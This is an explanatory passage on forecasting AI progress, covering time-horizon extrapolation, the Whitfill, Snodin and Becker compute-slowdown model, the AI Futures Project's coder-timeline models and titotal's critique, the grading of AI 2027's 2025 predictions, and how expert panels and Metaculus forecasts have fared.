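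Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power. Their main model leaves out the number of researchers. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of experimental compute, where λ and φ come from the earlier research equation. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's computing power, the growth of its total compute determines the long-run growth of both training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

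The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025. In the model, this can happen only if each 1% of extra effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. In OpenAI's data, the two grew at nearly the same rate. If the rates are equal, the horizon doubles every six months when compute quadruples every year, and takes a year to double when compute only doubles every year.

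To model the slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth then continues at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years.

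A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the growth they require happens after it begins. If growth drops to a third of its old rate in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives two years late, and one due in 2031 arrives six years late.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and the horizon on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes trained with the same methods, so differences in the horizon should come from compute alone. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they corrected for models trained on more or less data than was efficient.

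The line leveled off slightly for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Adding researchers to the model had a much smaller effect, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The weakest assumption is that AI can't replace experiments. Whitfill and colleagues say that this rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, and that their model holds only until one begins. The rule also fits recent data poorly. METR's doubling time since 2024 is less than half its value since 2019, so the rule implies that compute should have started growing more than twice as fast. Estimates of training compute show no such change. Either the acceleration is partly temporary or something other than compute can change the slope.

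The projected slowdown may not happen on schedule either. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters behind the model described below, wrote in 2026 that he expected more spending on AI infrastructure than he had expected in December 2025.

Misjudging a single driver can spoil a forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to see when developers could afford it. In a retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander finds that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain, while 200% a year compounds to a 243-fold gain.

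The 30% came mainly from a study of image recognition at AlexNet's level. By then researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task, while harder tasks still had plenty of room for improvement. The error came from extending a trend measured on the wrong task, not from a new factor, and Cotra had said she was least sure of this number.

### Simulating the feedback

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group supported the scenario with a computer model of when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply.

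One version of the model started with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. It ran thousands of simulations with different values for most of the uncertain parameters. In about 45% of them, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In 10%, growth was slower than exponential, and the rest assumed a constant doubling time. In every run, AI also sped up research as it improved, so even the runs that assumed a constant doubling time produced faster-than-exponential growth.

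The 10% matters a great deal. Without any help from AI in research, the doublings take

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

in total, after which the horizon is infinite. If each doubling took 5% less time, the total would be 90 months, and with no shortening the horizon would never become infinite.

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. He pointed out that the 45 months don't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of human work would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could manage 15 minutes. He also objected that the 10% was a guess and that the model included no uncertainty about it.

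titotal then fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. Both matched the past almost perfectly, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Another reader of the code, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, had already set the probability of this kind of growth to about zero in his own runs.

The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which conceded several errors. The most important was in how the model calculated the growth of AI's help with research. The model put the speed-up at 1.1 at the start and 8.5 for a superhuman coder, and used their geometric mean, 3.06, as the halfway point. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had meant to apply the mean to the part above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, giving a halfway speed-up of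 only 1.87. When extended to earlier dates, the faulty version implied that early AI tools had slowed research.

Fixing this error moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. This and other corrections, some from another critic, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The original model's stated range covered uncertainty about its parameters but not the chance of a mistake in the code.

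On faster-than-exponential growth, the project gave no ground and said it should have put more than 45% on it. It offers two arguments.

- AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If finite computing power is enough to build such AI, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially in effective compute (measured on a logarithmic scale).
- Long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes. A model that gets better at these improves at many long tasks at once, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge.

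An infinite horizon is more plausible than it sounds. Suppose people have a 2% chance of finishing an enormous project. An AI that could make 100 independent attempts in the same time, and could tell which had worked, would have an 87% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.98^100). This advantage depends largely on whether the AI can recognise success, which is hard for the work that takes people longest.

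The project also replied to the nanosecond objection that its curve links the doubling time to what AI can do rather than to the date, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should also start with slower doublings. This is a good reply, but it doesn't help anyone choose between titotal's two curves. The project agrees that many curves fit the data and says it relies mostly on the conceptual arguments.

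Those arguments make it plausible that growth will eventually speed up, but they don't show when. Lifland guesses that the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take people weeks to months. He accepts that the formula, which makes each doubling faster than the last from a horizon of 15 minutes on, is too aggressive for short tasks. METR can't yet measure horizons of several weeks, so the disputed part of the curve remains untested.

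### The newer model

At the end of 2025 the project published a new model with a slightly weaker milestone, the *automated coder*. This is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The model at first used time horizons to forecast when this milestone would be reached, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

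In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gives most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. A simplified version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at 5 months, and the uplift level for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

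That result depends on the starting uplift, which is very hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's second trial, as roughly the lowest plausible value. With that value, the same calculation gives 44 months. The uplift reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Those figures would suggest a much earlier date, but they may be biased upward.

The full model can use revenue or time horizons instead of uplift, and all three give similar dates. This agreement makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but it is weak evidence because the three versions share the same model of research feedback and the same projections of compute and labour. The forecasters also chose the parameters by judgement, and admit that they might have subconsciously steered towards their existing views.

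The AI Futures Project's model accounts for known slowdowns by assuming that compute and human labour grow more slowly further into the future, which extends the late end of its forecast range, as the project explains in a reply to a reader. Forecasters adjust for unknown factors by hand. Halstead's runs of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%, partly for "unknown unknowns". In a quarter of his runs, he also set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, in case research contains slow steps that the model omits.

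Lifland also moves the model's dates later, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible data shortages. He made a larger adjustment in 2025, when the old model gave a median of December 2028 and he chose 2030. He now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth.

These adjustments serve the same purpose as the 20% in the example above. They are also guesses, but readers can see them and change any they disagree with.

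The project now states that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Before the summer update, it had implied that it was adjusting for such slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. Readers who want to know when something will actually happen therefore have to allow for pauses like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and for any stricter rules that follow.

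The condition also makes the forecasts harder to score. If no automated coder exists in 2030 and companies have paused several times, the forecast may have been wrong or its condition may not have held. Someone would have to estimate how much delay the pauses caused before deciding which.

### Pooling judgement

Participants in a survey or on a forecasting site can consider any factor they think of, including politics, but the result rarely shows how much weight they gave to each. Two panels may produce the same median forecast even if everyone on one expects steady progress, while the other is split evenly between people who expect progress to accelerate sharply and people who expect it to stall.

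The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Framing the same question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Such a forecast can reflect news quickly because people can change their minds. In the survey, the median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and the date for full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. Changes that large in one year suggest that neither survey's median was very stable, though they don't show which was more accurate.

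### The grading of *AI 2027*

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the specific predictions for 2025 that it had made in *AI 2027*. Its main estimate, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), is that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5%, up from 72% |
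| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | Rising to 1.9 by late 2026 | Well behind pace |

The 65% depends on how the group averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which grew mostly as predicted. The group didn't want compute to dominate the result, so it first averaged within categories such as benchmarks, compute and revenue, which gave overall figures from 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

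The choice of comparison curve and benchmark score matters as much. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), called the SWE-bench prediction "remarkably close" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September. The review probably used Anthropic's higher figures, from runs in which the model could make several attempts and submit the best.

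The low grade for AI's effect on research may also be too harsh. The AI Futures Project says in reply to a comment that it published the scenario before METR's first trial and had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from a starting point that was set too high, rather than from slow progress since then.

By the summer of 2026, the group put the pace at 70% to 90% and used about 75% as its working figure. At 75%, the scenario's automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. But the rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up, because the group also changed its method, dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the large miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about compute.

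Revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario, according to a comment from the project on Second Thoughts. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion a year in 2026, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Some of the political predictions for 2026 have done worse. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-year, and the group sees no sign of that.

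A pace of 75% does not necessarily mean the forecast failed, because the scenario was faster than its writers' median forecasts when it came out. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But a reader in April 2025 who took the scenario literally would have expected too much too soon in most areas except revenue.

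The group's own dates got later during 2025 and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the end of 2025 and April 2026, partly because of METR's new task set. A shift of well over a year in about three months gives some idea of how uncertain these dates are.

Another well-known extrapolation is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The review *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) leaves open his central claim that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It rates revenue as far below his figure of about $100 billion a year, citing about $19 to 20 billion for Anthropic in the spring. That assessment was soon out of date, because Anthropic's reported revenue had more than tripled by the end of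 July.

### How the panels did

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions) to predict near-term AI progress. In 2025 it compared their forecasts with the actual results on three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the gold medal by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, treats this kind of underestimate as a reason to be careful with the same groups' long-range forecasts.

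Respondents to the later AI 2025 forecasting survey made the opposite error on benchmarks. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best actual score was 81%. But they predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that overshooting on benchmarks shouldn't change the views of forecasters as a whole by much.

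The 2022 forecasters had seen little of the progress that followed, while the 2025 forecasters had just watched scores rise very quickly. Both groups may have extrapolated from what they had recently seen. If so, pooled judgement is more like extending a curve than it appears, but two surveys with different participants and questions aren't enough to show that this happened.

Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, so the two forecasts don't have to go together. When they do, benchmark results provide an early test of the longer forecast.

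Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has shrunk from about 50 years to about five. The forecasts have moved much less since February 2026, when, according to Wesney, the median dates were February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for a stricter version that includes robotics. By 26 July, the first date had moved six months later, to August 2028, and the second nine months earlier, to October 2032.

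The nearer date moved six months later, while the further one moved nine months earlier. In February, forecasters expected to wait 24 months for weakly general AI, and five months later they expected to wait 25. One such delay is small compared with their uncertainty, though repeated delays would eventually count against them.

Neither question has resolved, so these shifts show only that people changed their minds. If the new date differs from the old one by 20 years, at least one of them must be off by 10 years or more. That may be the new date, since a group can move together towards a wrong answer, especially when its members read the same charts.

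### What so few results can show

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, along with the lack of independent checks on influential models. The example with a 20% yearly risk shows how serious the lack of resolved forecasts is. Suppose one forecaster says that the doubling time will never lengthen and another gives it a 20% chance of lengthening each year. The second forecaster gives three years without a break a 51% chance, so such a record would favour the first by only about two to one. Even ten years without a break would favour the first by only about nine to one. A break would immediately refute the first forecaster's model.

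A handful of results may also provide less information than they seem to if they share a cause. The four results that surprised the Forecasting Research Institute's panels may amount to one surprise, because they all depended on language models improving faster than expected. The same is true of many of the 15 predictions in *AI 2027*.

The resolved forecasts can still show which assumptions failed. Cotra named the drivers of the forecast, so critics could find the wrong one and replace it. The AI Futures Project published its code, and outsiders found errors that had shifted its forecast date by years. A pooled median is harder to correct this way. This is a good reason to prefer forecasts with explicit assumptions, though nobody has shown that they have been more accurate.

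Comparing the methods properly requires a case where they disagree, and the compute slowdown that OpenAI's projections implied for about 2028 could be one. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, growth in the time horizon would slow in proportion. Someone extending the curve would expect no change, and in the AI Futures model, AI's own research can make up for some of the lost compute. If compute growth halves, a year or two of reliable measurements might be enough to distinguish these forecasts, provided someone has by then built tasks long enough to measure the horizon.
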